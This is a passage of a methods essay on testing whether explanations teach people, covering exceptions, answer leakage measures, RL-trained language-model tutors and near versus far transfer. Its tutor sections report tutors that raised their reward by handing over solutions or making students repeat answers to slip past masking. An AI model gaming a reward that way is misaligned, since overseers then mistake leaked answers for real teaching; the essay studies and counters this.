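People can also learn a real pattern and then use it where it doesn't hold. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were called Dax and which Kez. Each description contained a unique colour and a clue to whether the vehicle suited a cold or a warm climate. Climate always predicted the name for half the participants, but for the others it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, and which two varied from round to round. Only the colours were fully reliable for that second group. Participants guessed each name, learned the right answer, and then either explained it or thought aloud. They continued until they got all ten right or finished 15 rounds.

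When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers had learned more about climate and less about the colours. When a new item combined a climate clue with a colour from the other category, they were more likely to go by climate. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did not impair learning, and explainers tended to learn slightly faster, though the difference was not significant.

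A second experiment with 164 people replaced the vehicles with descriptions of ten individuals who donated to charity rarely or often. Age and personality predicted how often they donated, and each pattern had two exceptions in one version of the task. Explaining again increased errors when there were exceptions and had no significant effect when there were none. The extra errors persisted through the fifth and final round, even though participants were told the right answer every time. They were clearest for the exceptions, but the evidence that explaining hurt more on exceptions than on other individuals was only marginal (p = 0.054).

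Williams and colleagues attribute both the benefits and the errors to people's tendency to look for broad patterns when explaining. They also suggest that being asked to explain may make little difference to people who already have good instruction, so it is uncertain whether reading an AI's explanation has the same effect. But an explanation that states a neat general rule could plausibly encourage people to overlook exceptions, and a test with only items that follow the rule would not detect this.

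Probe sets therefore also need items to which the rule should not apply. Suppose a new account is harmless when the supplier has confirmed it by telephone. A clerk who learned the original rule without this exception would score 100% on all eight kinds of unconfirmed invoice but would wrongly reject every confirmed invoice with a new account and a high amount. The researcher could also include payments that the rule was not meant for, such as a new employee's first expense claim, which naturally comes with a new account.

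Such items test people fairly only if they could have learned where the rule stops, either from the taught items or from the explanation. In the vehicle experiment, people could always rely on the colours. The researcher should also report these items separately and give them to comparable people who received no explanations. Without the rule in mind, those people might approve more of the confirmed invoices, so explanations could worsen decisions on the exceptions while improving them on everything else.

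## Testing without the explanation, and checking whether it gave the answer away

A well-designed probe set can't show what clerks have learned if a remark beside each test invoice gives away the verdict. The clerk who goes by urgent wording would score 100% on the four unseen kinds instead of 0%, because she could follow the remark. The researcher therefore has to remove the explanations from the test. It also helps to know how often the explanations gave away the verdict during teaching, because the more often they did, the less a high score at that stage shows about learning.

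### How an explanation gives the answer away

An explanation can give away the answer without stating it. The remarks below are all about the same fraudulent invoice, which has a 12-day-old account and an amount four times the usual.

| Form of leakage | Remark | What is left for the clerk to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | "This one is a fraud." | Nothing |
| Decisive step | "The account counts as new and the amount counts as high." | Put the two together |
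| Telling wording | "Note the suspiciously round total." | Notice the adverb |
| Narrow hint | "The amount is far too high. Was the account opened in the last 60 days?" | Read one date |

Narrow hints can look like good teaching because they are often phrased as questions. Some of the AI maths tutors in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* were instructed not to give answers away, but still asked questions like "2+3=?", which left the student only the last sum to do. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, counts such hints as leakage, along with answers and decisive calculations, when the tutor is not permitted to reveal that much.

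When an explanation is meant to teach a decision rule, leakage is better defined as giving away the decision on the item at hand than as stating the rule. Macina and colleagues consider a maths tutor to have given away the solution if it names the key method before the student has tried anything. By that standard, telling the clerks that invoices with a new account and a high amount are fraudulent would count as leakage, even though that is the rule the explanation is supposed to teach.

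Leakage can produce a large explanation effect by itself. Suppose that 40% of the remarks leak the correct verdict, that clerks always follow those, and that the other remarks don't help at all. Clerks who would be right 55% of the time by themselves then score

accuracy with explanations = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 73%

The explanation effect is 18 percentage points, but accuracy returns to 55% once the remarks are gone.

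Clerks might still learn from a leaked verdict, because an invoice with the right answer attached is a worked example. The Czech speakers described earlier got better at spotting AI-written text from feedback alone. But the clerks would have learned the same from any other source of right answers, so their learning shouldn't be credited to the explanation in particular.

### Four ways to check

The most important check is to test clerks, including the comparison group, on new invoices without help. The invoices have to be new because clerks may remember verdicts that leaked earlier. If the explanation effect was 18 points during teaching and is zero on this test, the explanations helped clerks decide but didn't teach them anything they could use on their own.

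An unaided test can't show why the effect disappeared. The remarks may have given away the verdicts or stated the rule too badly for anyone to understand, or people may have forgotten the rule. The test should also include probe items to expose shortcuts.

To look for leakage directly, the researcher can show people the explanation without the item and ask them to guess the verdict. Suppose fraudulent and genuine invoices are equally common, and each remark either gives the verdict away completely or says nothing about it. People then guess right on all the leaking remarks and half of the others, so

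share of explanations that leak = 2 × accuracy of guesses − 1

If people guess correctly 80% of the time, 60% of the remarks give the answer away. This is only a rough guide, because real remarks often give it away partially.

Testing only newcomers may underestimate how much the explanations give away, because newcomers haven't learned which words go with which answers. Someone who has never seen the hints about Reddit posts might not realise that "calibrated" tends to accompany AI-written text, but regular readers could pick this up. Some of the guessers should therefore first judge a block of items with the explanations and the right answers. If they then guess much better than the newcomers, they have probably learned to infer the answer from the wording.

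This check misses narrow hints. For example, a question about the account's opening date reveals little to someone who can't see the date. The check can also raise a false alarm, because a good explanation may mention a new account and a high amount, which lets anyone who knows the rule infer the verdict. A high guessing rate is a reason to examine unaided performance closely, but it doesn't by itself prove that the explanations fail to teach.

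Researchers can also compare the explanation group with a group that sees only the verdicts. The food experiment had such a group, and most of the improvement over people without any AI came with the recommendations alone. To study learning, the researcher would also give this group the unaided test. If it does as well as the group that read full explanations, the reasons added nothing to what people learned from the items and their verdicts. If the explanation group does better, the reasons probably helped, though the comparison doesn't show whether people learned a rule or a shortcut from them. The verdicts must be as accurate as the explainer's, because otherwise the groups differ in more than whether they see reasons.

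The remaining check is to hide the explainer's words, which matters most when a language model plays the student. The model's only memory of the lesson is the text it is given, so it can copy from the tutor's messages if they are still there. Replacing those messages with a placeholder prevents this, but the student's own messages remain. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's unmasked messages.

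Masking has no exact counterpart for people, because they still remember explanations that have been taken off the screen, and the test is meant to measure what they remember. Notes are more like the simulated student's own messages. Copies of old verdicts help a clerk little with new invoices, but a clerk who wrote down the rule can apply it without having learned it. If clerks won't have their notes at work, the researcher should take those away too.

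### Earlier measures for written explanations

Before anyone trained tutors this way, researchers had developed scores that try to separate an explanation's useful content from the answer it leaks. The three described here all use a language model as the reader, which makes it practical to score thousands of explanations.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to know how much an explanation helps an observer predict an AI's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They trained a second model as the observer, sometimes hiding the question and sometimes the explanation so that it learned to use both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Its benefit is 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score,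 or LAS, gives the two groups of explanations equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average benefit of leaking explanations + average benefit of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 2 points, while 100 don't leak, so they can help only through their content, and lower it by 10. The plain average is a gain of 0.8 points, but LAS is −4 points because it gives the two groups equal weight. Similarly, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer predicted 93.7% of the answers correctly with one model's explanations, but LAS was −15.8 points.

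Explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and 97% of the time for the sentence task. Hase and colleagues did not consider this a fault in itself, since it is hard to justify an answer without hinting at it, but they wanted to stop leakage from dominating the score. Their test for leakage would need to be adjusted for the invoices, because with two possible verdicts the observer guesses right half the time even when nothing leaks.

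They also checked the model observer against people by playing the observer for 600 examples. In 87 cases, a person could tell the answer from the explanation alone but the model could not, and the reverse happened in 45. The model's leakage labels correlated moderately well with the human ones (0.53), but the model and human measurements of how much each explanation helped correlated only weakly (0.29). Online workers also rated the explanations, and the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away, so a developer who rewards highly rated explanations could be rewarding leakage.

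Hase and colleagues also tried to reduce leakage through training. They rewarded an explainer when the observer succeeded with the question and explanation together, and subtracted a term for success with the explanation alone. In one case leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

LAS can still give a high score to an explanation that merely restates the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, addressed this by comparing each explanation with an empty one, made by joining the question and the answer into a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Their score asks how much more probable the answer becomes when a model reads the real explanation as well:

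REV = log(probability of the answer given both explanations) − log(probability of the answer given the empty one)

If the probability rises from 60% to 90%, the score is 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score near zero means the explanation added nothing, and a negative score means it pointed away from the answer. This resembles a verdict-only control, with a model in place of the people. But the empty explanation contains the answer, so if the model just copies it, the first probability is already close to 100% and even an excellent explanation can't raise it much.

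Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, make this criticism and use a different method. They first train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, expecting it to be too weak to reason and to rely on giveaway words. They find the words that most influence its predictions and have another model rewrite them to suit other possible answers. They rewrite these words instead of deleting them because the same phrases usually contain both leaked and useful information. Finally, they train the reader on the original and rewritten explanations together, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever changed. The score is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer when this reader gets the explanation as well as the question.

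They tested the scores on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Each column below has its own scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA without its corrections | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
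| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Only the last column has the desired pattern, in which the facts score about the same whether or not the answer follows them, and explanations that contain only the answer score low. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because there is no non-leaking group to average. The advantage is less clear for ordinary explanations. Jiang and colleagues report that RORA ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did, but so did the version without corrections.

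The main limitation of all three scores is that the reader answers with the explanation in view. The scores can help a researcher discard explanations that contain only a verdict, but they don't measure what the reader can do once the explanation is gone. Research on AI tutors has since come closer to measuring this by testing a simulated student after the lesson.

### Rewarding a tutor for what the student can do afterwards

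A test after the lesson is not enough if the lesson is still in view, as it was in TutorRL, the method of *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. After the conversation, the simulated student solves the same problem several times, and the reward is

reward = share of correct solutions − λ if any judge rejects the conversation

The judges are language models that check for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If telling the student the answer raises the share of correct solutions from 30% to 90%, it adds 0.6 to the reward. With a penalty of 0.5, telling would still raise the reward by 0.1, even if the judges always detected it. A penalty above 1 would outweigh any possible gain, so telling could raise the reward only if the judges missed it.

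The tutor trained with no penalty raised the student's success by 36.2 points over its score before the conversation, and gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. The untrained tutor raised success by 11.3 points and gave away the solution in 29.3%. With a penalty of 1.5, the improvement was 21.2 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations. That share did not fall steadily as the penalty increased, since it was 10.6% at 0.75 but 18.4% at 1.0. The larger improvement with no penalty doesn't show better teaching, because the student could usually read the solution in the conversation. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* acknowledges that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer, and that no real students took part.

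Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's messages and tested the student on a new variant of the problem, as described earlier, so that copying would no longer help. A language model makes each variant by changing the numbers or the story. For example, a student who has worked out the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 has to find it for 34,034.

The student attempts the variant 16 times before any conversation, which gives a starting score, and 16 times afterwards. The reward depends on the *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

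gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 25% to 40% has gained 15 of a possible 75 points, or 0.20. Going from 80% to 84% is also a gain of 0.20, so the tutor has as much reason to work on hard problems as on easy ones. If the student doesn't improve, the gain is the difference between the scores.

The tutor receives this gain only if the conversation passes two checks by a language model judge, one for factual errors and one for handing over the solution. The factual check also rejects conversations in which the tutor gets the student to repeat the tutor's words, which is meant to close the loophole in masking. If the conversation fails either check, the tutor's reward is −0.2, however well the student does. Positive gains are reduced if the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are too long.

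The three parts of this design are the new variant, the masking, and the pair of checks. To see what each contributes, Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full design and then with each part removed in turn. They evaluated all the versions in the same way on 494 held-out problems. They also used 500 recorded conversations in which human teachers had tutored students played by language models. They had each tutor write the next message at a point partway through a conversation, then compared it with what the teacher had written.

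| Version of the training | Normalized gain | Solution handed over | Win rate over human teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without masking | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without the new variant | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% figure is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, so they couldn't give away the answer. This happened because the tutor often used up its allowance on hidden reasoning.

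The gains are almost identical, although the tutors behaved very differently. Macina and colleagues conclude that the new test stopped rewarding the tutor for giving away the answer but didn't penalize it for doing so, so the checks were still needed. The conclusion fits the results, but they removed both checks together, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the ban on handing over solutions.

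The tutor without the new variant also handed over answers more often, even though it still faced the checks and the mask. One plausible reason is that a student can reuse a written-down answer on the same problem but not on a variant with a different answer.

The flat gains may also mean that the test is insensitive. Two tutors from outside the study gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations and still achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while most competent tutors achieved between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. They also found that tutors were rewarded for messages with no content, because the student made progress by itself. Testing a student with a tutor that only said "go on" would provide the missing baseline. Without it, the normalized gain shows how much the student improved over the conversation, but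 not how much of that improvement the explanations caused.

The win rate varied much more, but it came from a model trained to recognise good teaching, which compared single messages. No student had to solve anything after reading them, so the win rate doesn't measure learning. On a second collection of conversations, the tutor trained without the checks won slightly more often than the full version (74.0% against 72.4%). The drop from 78% to 56% is therefore evidence that testing on a new problem changed how the tutor teaches, in a way that one scoring model preferred.

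The full design worked across four model sizes, though not equally well. For the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, the gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and the win rate from 82% to 89%, while handovers stayed at 9%. For the 14-billion-parameter tutor, the win rate hardly changed. The comparison that removes one part at a time is more limited because it used one model size, one training run and one saved version for each row of the table. The confidence intervals on the gains, such as 0.21 to 0.29 for the full design, reflect variation between problems but not between training runs. All the gains were measured on a single simulated student, which was also used in training, and no human learners took part.

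### How much leakage people find depends on how they look

Macina and colleagues measured a leak rate of 83% for a TutorRL model, one of the two outside tutors that leaked so often. TutorRL's own developers had found leaks in at most about a quarter of conversations with the tutors they trained with a penalty. These figures don't contradict each other, because the judges were different models with different instructions. For instance, Macina and colleagues counted naming the method too early as a leak. The percentage of explanations that leak is therefore meaningful only together with the definition and the judge used to measure it.

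Another study supports this caution. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted a children's science tutor as leaking when it used key terms that the child was supposed to discover. A large model with no special training leaked nearly every time, and a much smaller trained one rarely did, though the test had only 30 questions and a simulated child. In training, they penalized the model for using these terms unless the child had already used them, since repeating them gives nothing away. A count of leaks in the invoice remarks would need a similar exception for facts printed on the invoice.

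Lists of forbidden words don't reliably prevent leaks, because an explainer can rephrase the answer. Kadir adjusted a rule-based checker until it classified every message in a development set correctly, but it caught none of the leaks in a new set that disguised them differently. A checker that assessed meaning caught most of them. Researchers should therefore test any leakage detector on explanations that weren't used to build it, just as they should test recipients on new items.

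### When telling the answer is good teaching

The case against leakage seems too broad, because good teachers often tell students the answer. A textbook may solve one equation in full before setting the next as an exercise, which can save beginners a lot of fruitless guessing. *The Assistance Dilemma* is named for the problem that students who get too little help struggle, while those who get too much leave the work to the tutor. Even Macina and colleagues' judge allowed the tutor to demonstrate a method on a different example.

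Many explanations of decisions are worked examples. "Reject this invoice, because the account is 12 days old and the amount is four times the usual" gives the clerk the answer, so her decision on that invoice doesn't show what she has learned. But the explanation may prepare her for the next invoice better than a vague hint would. Kadir similarly accepts that the same text can be improper when a student is supposed to work out the answer and appropriate as an authorised worked solution, and does not claim that withholding answers improves learning.

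Leakage is therefore a fault in teaching only if the student doesn't then do well unaided. By that standard, the results of Macina and colleagues don't show that the frequent handovers did harm, since the simulated student did about as well on new problems either way. But they also don't show that telling is harmless for people. The mask deletes every worked step the tutor wrote, some of which a person might remember, so a masked test of a simulated student is likely to undervalue telling. The mask also keeps the student's own messages word for word, though a person would forget much of what they wrote, so the test could overvalue getting the student to write things down.

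A reward that ends with one problem can also miss the benefit of withdrawing support. The largest tutor in that study increased its requests for students to justify their reasoning from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, but it stopped setting independent work altogether. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of the training conversations, since withdrawing support helps only over several problems. The same limit would apply to a teacher who solves the first problem in full, leaves a few steps out of the second and gives no help with the third.

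Researchers who want to keep full explanations can avoid much of the difficulty by having clerks decide on each invoice before they read its explanation. A leaked verdict then can't raise their score on that invoice, and improvement from one invoice to the next is at least some evidence of learning. The verdict-only group would also decide first, so both groups would learn the right answers but only one would also learn the reasons. Both would still need the unaided test at the end, on items whose verdicts they haven't been told.

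## Choosing how the test items should differ: near and far transfer

The new invoices in an unaided test can differ from the taught ones in many ways. Machine-learning researchers describe data as *out of distribution* when it comes from a different source than a model's training data. For the clerks, this would include invoices from another industry, refund requests, and invoices that a colleague reads out over the telephone. A clerk might cope well with one of these changes and badly with the others, so the claim that an explanation works out of distribution means little until the researcher says what changed. The test should include the change that clerks will meet when they use what they learned.

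Education researchers have had the same trouble with the word "transfer", meaning the use of learning in a new situation. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review that found researchers often didn't define the term in studies from 2003 to 2009. Two studies that both report successful transfer may therefore have found different things.

### Nine ways in which a test can differ

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern content, or what people carry over. *Learned skill* ranges from a specific procedure to a general principle. *Performance change* is the kind of improvement the test measures, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach. *Memory demands* depend on whether people need only carry out what they learned, or must also remember it and recognise that it applies.

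The other six dimensions concern context. They are the knowledge domain, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity (functional context), the other people involved (social context) and the form in which the task appears (modality).

The table applies all nine dimensions to clerks who learned the invoice rule while working alone in a training room, from written explanations of invoices on a screen. For the three content dimensions, "near" means less demanding and "far" means more demanding.

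| Dimension | Near version | Far version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Apply the two checks as taught | Apply the reason behind them, that large payments to unfamiliar accounts are risky, to a payment with other warning signs |
| Performance change | Give more accurate verdicts | Ask for the account's opening date when the form leaves it out |
| Memory demands | A notice says to check the account and the amount | Nothing indicates that the lesson applies |
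| Knowledge domain | Invoices from another industry | Insurance claims |
| Physical context | The same training room | The clerk's own desk |
| Temporal context | Later the same day | Three months later |
| Functional context | An exercise labelled as a fraud test | Ordinary work, where the aim is to pay suppliers on time |
| Social context | The clerk decides alone | The clerk decides with a manager who wants to pay |
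| Modality | The same on-screen form | A telephone call about the payment |

A single situation can be near on some dimensions and far on others. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns some genetics and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative how likely the relative's child is to have brown eyes. The subject is the same and little time has passed, but the student has gone from exam questions in a classroom to a conversation at a family gathering.

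The intended use determines which dimensions matter. If the company plans to move its clerks to the refund department three months after the training, the most relevant test would use refund requests after three months. But if the explanations don't help, that test alone can't show whether the new subject or the delay was the problem. To separate the two, the researcher could add refund requests on the day of the training and ordinary invoices after three months. Different clerks should take the early and late tests, because recalling something in a test strengthens people's memory of it.

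### Why there is no single figure for far transfer

Barnett and Ceci think that a century of argument about far transfer made little progress because researchers compared studies that differed on many of these dimensions. They conclude that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. In their reading, the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but for many key questions nobody has tested the conditions that matter most.

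If each of the nine dimensions had only two settings, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and an average over the few that researchers have studied would depend on which few they chose. An average within one study also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the explanation effect is 12 percentage points on refund requests the same day and 2 points on ordinary invoices after three months. With equal numbers of both, the average is 7 points. If refund requests make up 80% of the items, it is 10. Neither average estimates the effect on refund requests after three months, which is what the company wanted to know.

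The researcher should also decide what counts as near or far before seeing any results. *Transfer* discusses two experiments that seem to conflict. In one, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to the design of aeroplane wings. In the other, students failed to transfer what they had learned from one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review explains this by calling the first case relatively near and the second much farther. That may be right, but someone who hadn't seen the results could easily have labelled them the other way round. A discussion of transfer published by the National Academies points out that it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer which elements the two tasks must have shared.

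### Surface change and structural change

A refund request can look different from an invoice and still call for the same rule. *Surface change* alters features that are irrelevant to the rule, such as the layout of the form or the kind of business. *Structural change* alters the relation the rule depends on. For example, some criminals first make a tiny payment to see whether a stolen account works, so an unusually low amount can be the warning sign.

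To test whether clerks can apply the taught rule in a new setting, the researcher should change the surface details of the test items and keep their structure. If the structure changes, the rule may give the wrong verdict, so those items belong with the exceptions discussed earlier, such as the new accounts that suppliers had confirmed by telephone.

Psychologists have studied this distinction with problems that share a solution but differ in subject. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

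Some participants first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on any road leading to it, so he sent small groups along different roads to arrive together. Other participants read about a general who divided his army in the same way, but for a parade. Gick and Holyoak told both groups that the story might help and let them reread it. Of those who read about the fortress, 76% gave the solution, compared with 49% of those who read about the parade and 8% of those who read no story. Both stories had a military setting and the same solution, so the difference between 76% and 49% probably came from how well the general's problem matched the doctor's.

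### When people don't notice that a rule applies

Far fewer people used the fortress story when nobody suggested it. In another experiment, 27 students memorised it along with two irrelevant stories, for what they thought was a memory test, and then attempted the tumour problem. Twelve received a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who received no hint, only 3 (20%) found it, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

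Poor memory can't explain this result. On average, the students with a hint had recalled 32 of the story's 43 statements and those without had recalled 34. Most of the students without a hint evidently had the information they needed but didn't notice that it was relevant.

The groups were small, but other results agree. In Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's experiments (1980, 1983), about 10% of people solved the tumour problem with no story, about 30% solved it after a story on a very different subject, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint to use the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

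A low score on far items may therefore mean that clerks know the rule but don't realise that it applies to refund requests. To check this, the researcher can give far items with and without a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe this comparison as a common way to study whether people retrieve relevant information from memory. The hint should be vague, for instance "What you learned from the invoices may help with these requests." If it mentioned the account and the amount, it would teach part of the rule again. The comparison group, which practised on the same invoices without explanations, should receive the same hint in case the hint merely makes people try harder.

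Suppose the results on refund requests are as follows.

| Version | Clerks who had explanations | Comparison group | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 58% | 55% | 3 points |
| With a hint | 74% | 56% | 18 points |

A researcher who ran only the version without a hint might conclude that the explanations had taught clerks almost nothing useful for refunds. The hinted version shows that the clerks had learned something useful but seldom thought to apply it. If the effect had been 3 points in both versions, failure to notice that the rule applied would be an unlikely cause. The clerks might instead have forgotten the rule, never understood it, or been unable to work out what counts as a high amount for a refund.

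The researcher can assign clerks to one version at random or give everyone the hint halfway through. Gick and Holyoak used the second method with 20 people who had already begun working on the tumour problem when they memorised the fortress story. When they returned to the problem, 35% solved it without a hint and another 30% solved it after receiving one. Ten others followed the same procedure with an irrelevant story, and none found the solution after reading it, so extra attempts weren't enough by themselves. In a test with refund requests, the items after the hint should be new. Claims about everyday work should still rest on the version without a hint, because clerks won't be given hints on the job.

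Explanations may also differ in how well they help people notice when a rule applies. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to help people extract the general principle from a single story by asking them to summarise it, telling them the principle or showing them a diagram. According to *Transfer*, none of these methods improved transfer, but giving people several examples with different surface features did. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that people in those experiments who described the shared principle better were more likely to use it, with or without a hint.

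This suggests that a clearly stated rule may not be enough. An explainer might help clerks more by showing the same rule applied to several kinds of payment. But the evidence comes from people solving one unusual problem after reading a story or two, and Gick and Holyoak advise caution in generalising from it. Clerks who read dozens of explanations might behave differently.

### The dispute over whether far transfer occurs

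Some psychologists would expect most far probes to fail. Detterman (1993) argues that transfer is not an important explanation of intelligence, thinking or education, and that people rarely carry what they learn from one situation to another. His advice, quoted by Econlib (2011), is "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them." That is sensible for a company that knows which decisions its clerks will face, but less useful if they will have to detect kinds of fraud that don't exist yet.

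Research in schools gives this view some support. Many educators hoped that learning the programming language LOGO would make children better at solving problems in general. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) reports that studies comparing children who had learned LOGO with others mostly found no benefit of this kind. But many of these studies hadn't checked whether the children had learned LOGO well, so the lack of transfer is hard to interpret.

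In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005), the learning researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz, writing with David Sears, argue that the usual tests of transfer misjudge what people know. These tests measure whether people can apply an old solution directly to a new situation. But people also use earlier learning to make sense of a new situation, and this may only become visible once they have a chance to learn something. Bransford and his colleagues describe school superintendents who wanted pupils to be able to keep learning on their own after leaving school, an ability that a test of isolated problems doesn't measure.

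To test readiness to learn, the researcher could let both groups of clerks study 20 refund requests with the correct verdicts and then judge new ones alone. Suppose both groups score 55% before this practice, but afterwards the clerks who had explanations of invoices score 80% and the comparison group scores 70%. The explanations would have helped clerks learn to judge refunds, even though they gave no advantage before the practice.

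If Detterman is right, failure on the far probe is normal. Other explainers would probably fail too, so the result is weak evidence against this one, and the remedy would be to explain refund requests directly. In Bransford and Schwartz's view, the explanations may still have prepared clerks to learn, so the researcher should test that before rejecting the explainer.

Gick and Holyoak's results don't settle the matter, because most people failed to use the story without a hint, as Detterman would expect, but most succeeded with one. But on either view, a developer can't advertise the explainer for refunds if clerks will judge refund requests with no hint and no feedback, and the explanations don't help them under those conditions.

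### What each result allows one to say

In the table below, success means the explanation effect in an unaided test is clearly above zero. Failure means the effect is close to zero in a test large enough to detect a useful effect.

| Result | What one can say about the explainer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Near success | Its explanations taught people something they can use on closely similar items | Whether they learned the rule or a shortcut that also works on those items |
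| Near failure | Its explanations didn't prepare these people even for a small change | Whether they learned anything, which ordinary held-out items can help to show |
| Far success | Its explanations helped people with the kind of change tested | Whether they would help with other changes, and whether a shortcut works here too |
| Far failure | Its explanations gave people no useful advantage under the conditions tested | Whether people failed to notice the rule, failed to apply it or had forgotten it |

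The LOGO studies are a good reason to look at the near items first. If clerks fail those, a failure on the far items adds little, because the clerks may not have learned anything they could transfer. If they succeed on the near items but fail on the far ones, the hinted version and then the learning test can narrow down the cause.

*A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of how cognitive psychology applies to education, says the idea behind the distinction is that near transfer shows retention and far transfer shows conceptual understanding. But given the experiments with hints, it is risky to conclude that someone who fails at far transfer doesn't understand the rule. A clerk who judges refunds correctly as soon as she gets a vague hint probably already understood the rule.

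It would be odd if people failed on near items but succeeded on far ones. Before concluding that the explainer taught a deep principle, the researcher should repeat the test and check whether the far items happened to resemble the taught ones more closely than the near items did.

The explanation effect on far items can also be negative, because people sometimes carry over an idea that doesn't work. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students first suggested their own ways of capturing the fortress. Among the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That can't work, because the rays would still affect healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students had been asked to write down every idea, even ones they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw. The researcher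 can check for this kind of transfer in the clerks' errors on refund requests. If most of the errors are rejections of genuine requests with urgent wording, the clerks probably carried the shortcut over from the invoices.

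## Deciding how large the shift should be

The shift in the test invoices is large enough when people known to use the shortcut fail on them, and too large when people known to have learned the rule fail too. Both points depend on the rule, the shortcut and the people, so no single number works for every task. The researcher can find them for a particular task by testing people whose strategy is already known.

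### Calibrating with two reference groups

The researcher recruits two groups of clerks who take no part in the main study. The rule group is told the rule about new accounts and high amounts, while the shortcut group is told only that fraudsters write urgently. Both groups practise on taught invoices until they do about equally well. They then judge new invoices in several steps, with the invoices differing more from the taught ones at each step. They get no feedback during this test, because feedback would show the shortcut group that its cue had stopped working. Half of the invoices at each step are fraudulent, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

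The results might look like this.

| Step | What changes | Rule group | Shortcut group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The suppliers come from another industry | 88% | 87% | 1 point |
| 2 | Urgent wording also stops going along with fraud | 86% | 52% | 34 points |
| 3 | Clerks must also work out the account's age and the usual amount from scanned letters | 61% | 50% | 11 points |

Step 2 is the useful one because knowing the rule raises scores there by 34 points. If people who read an explainer's output score 87% at step 1, they could be using either strategy. At step 3, even clerks who were told the rule plainly score only 61%, so a low score there is weak evidence against the explainer.

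The reference scores also provide a scale for interpreting the main study's results. Recipients who score 69% at step 2 are halfway between the two reference groups, though only their individual scores can show whether they are a mixture of rule users and shortcut users. If there are several candidate shortcuts, each needs its own reference group, because a step that makes one shortcut fail may leave another working. The clerks who learned a shortcut should be told the real rule before they go back to work.

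Simple arithmetic can replace the reference groups for Colored MNIST, a collection of test images used in machine learning. The images are handwritten digits, tinted so that colour matches the label to a known degree. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a learner that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. A learner that uses only colour scores 90% in one part of the collection, 80% in another and 10% in a third, because that is how often colour agrees with the label in each. Moving from the first part to the second is a real shift, but using colour still scores higher than using shape.

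Real models behave much like the colour user. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), models trained with standard methods were highly accurate on the first two parts and did poorly on the third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that their accuracy on the third part was 10.5% or less. The size of a shift also depends on what the learner has already seen. When the first study added a part in which colour usually pointed the wrong way, but less often than in the hardest part, the worst result came much closer to the typical one.

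### Measuring the distance between two sets of items

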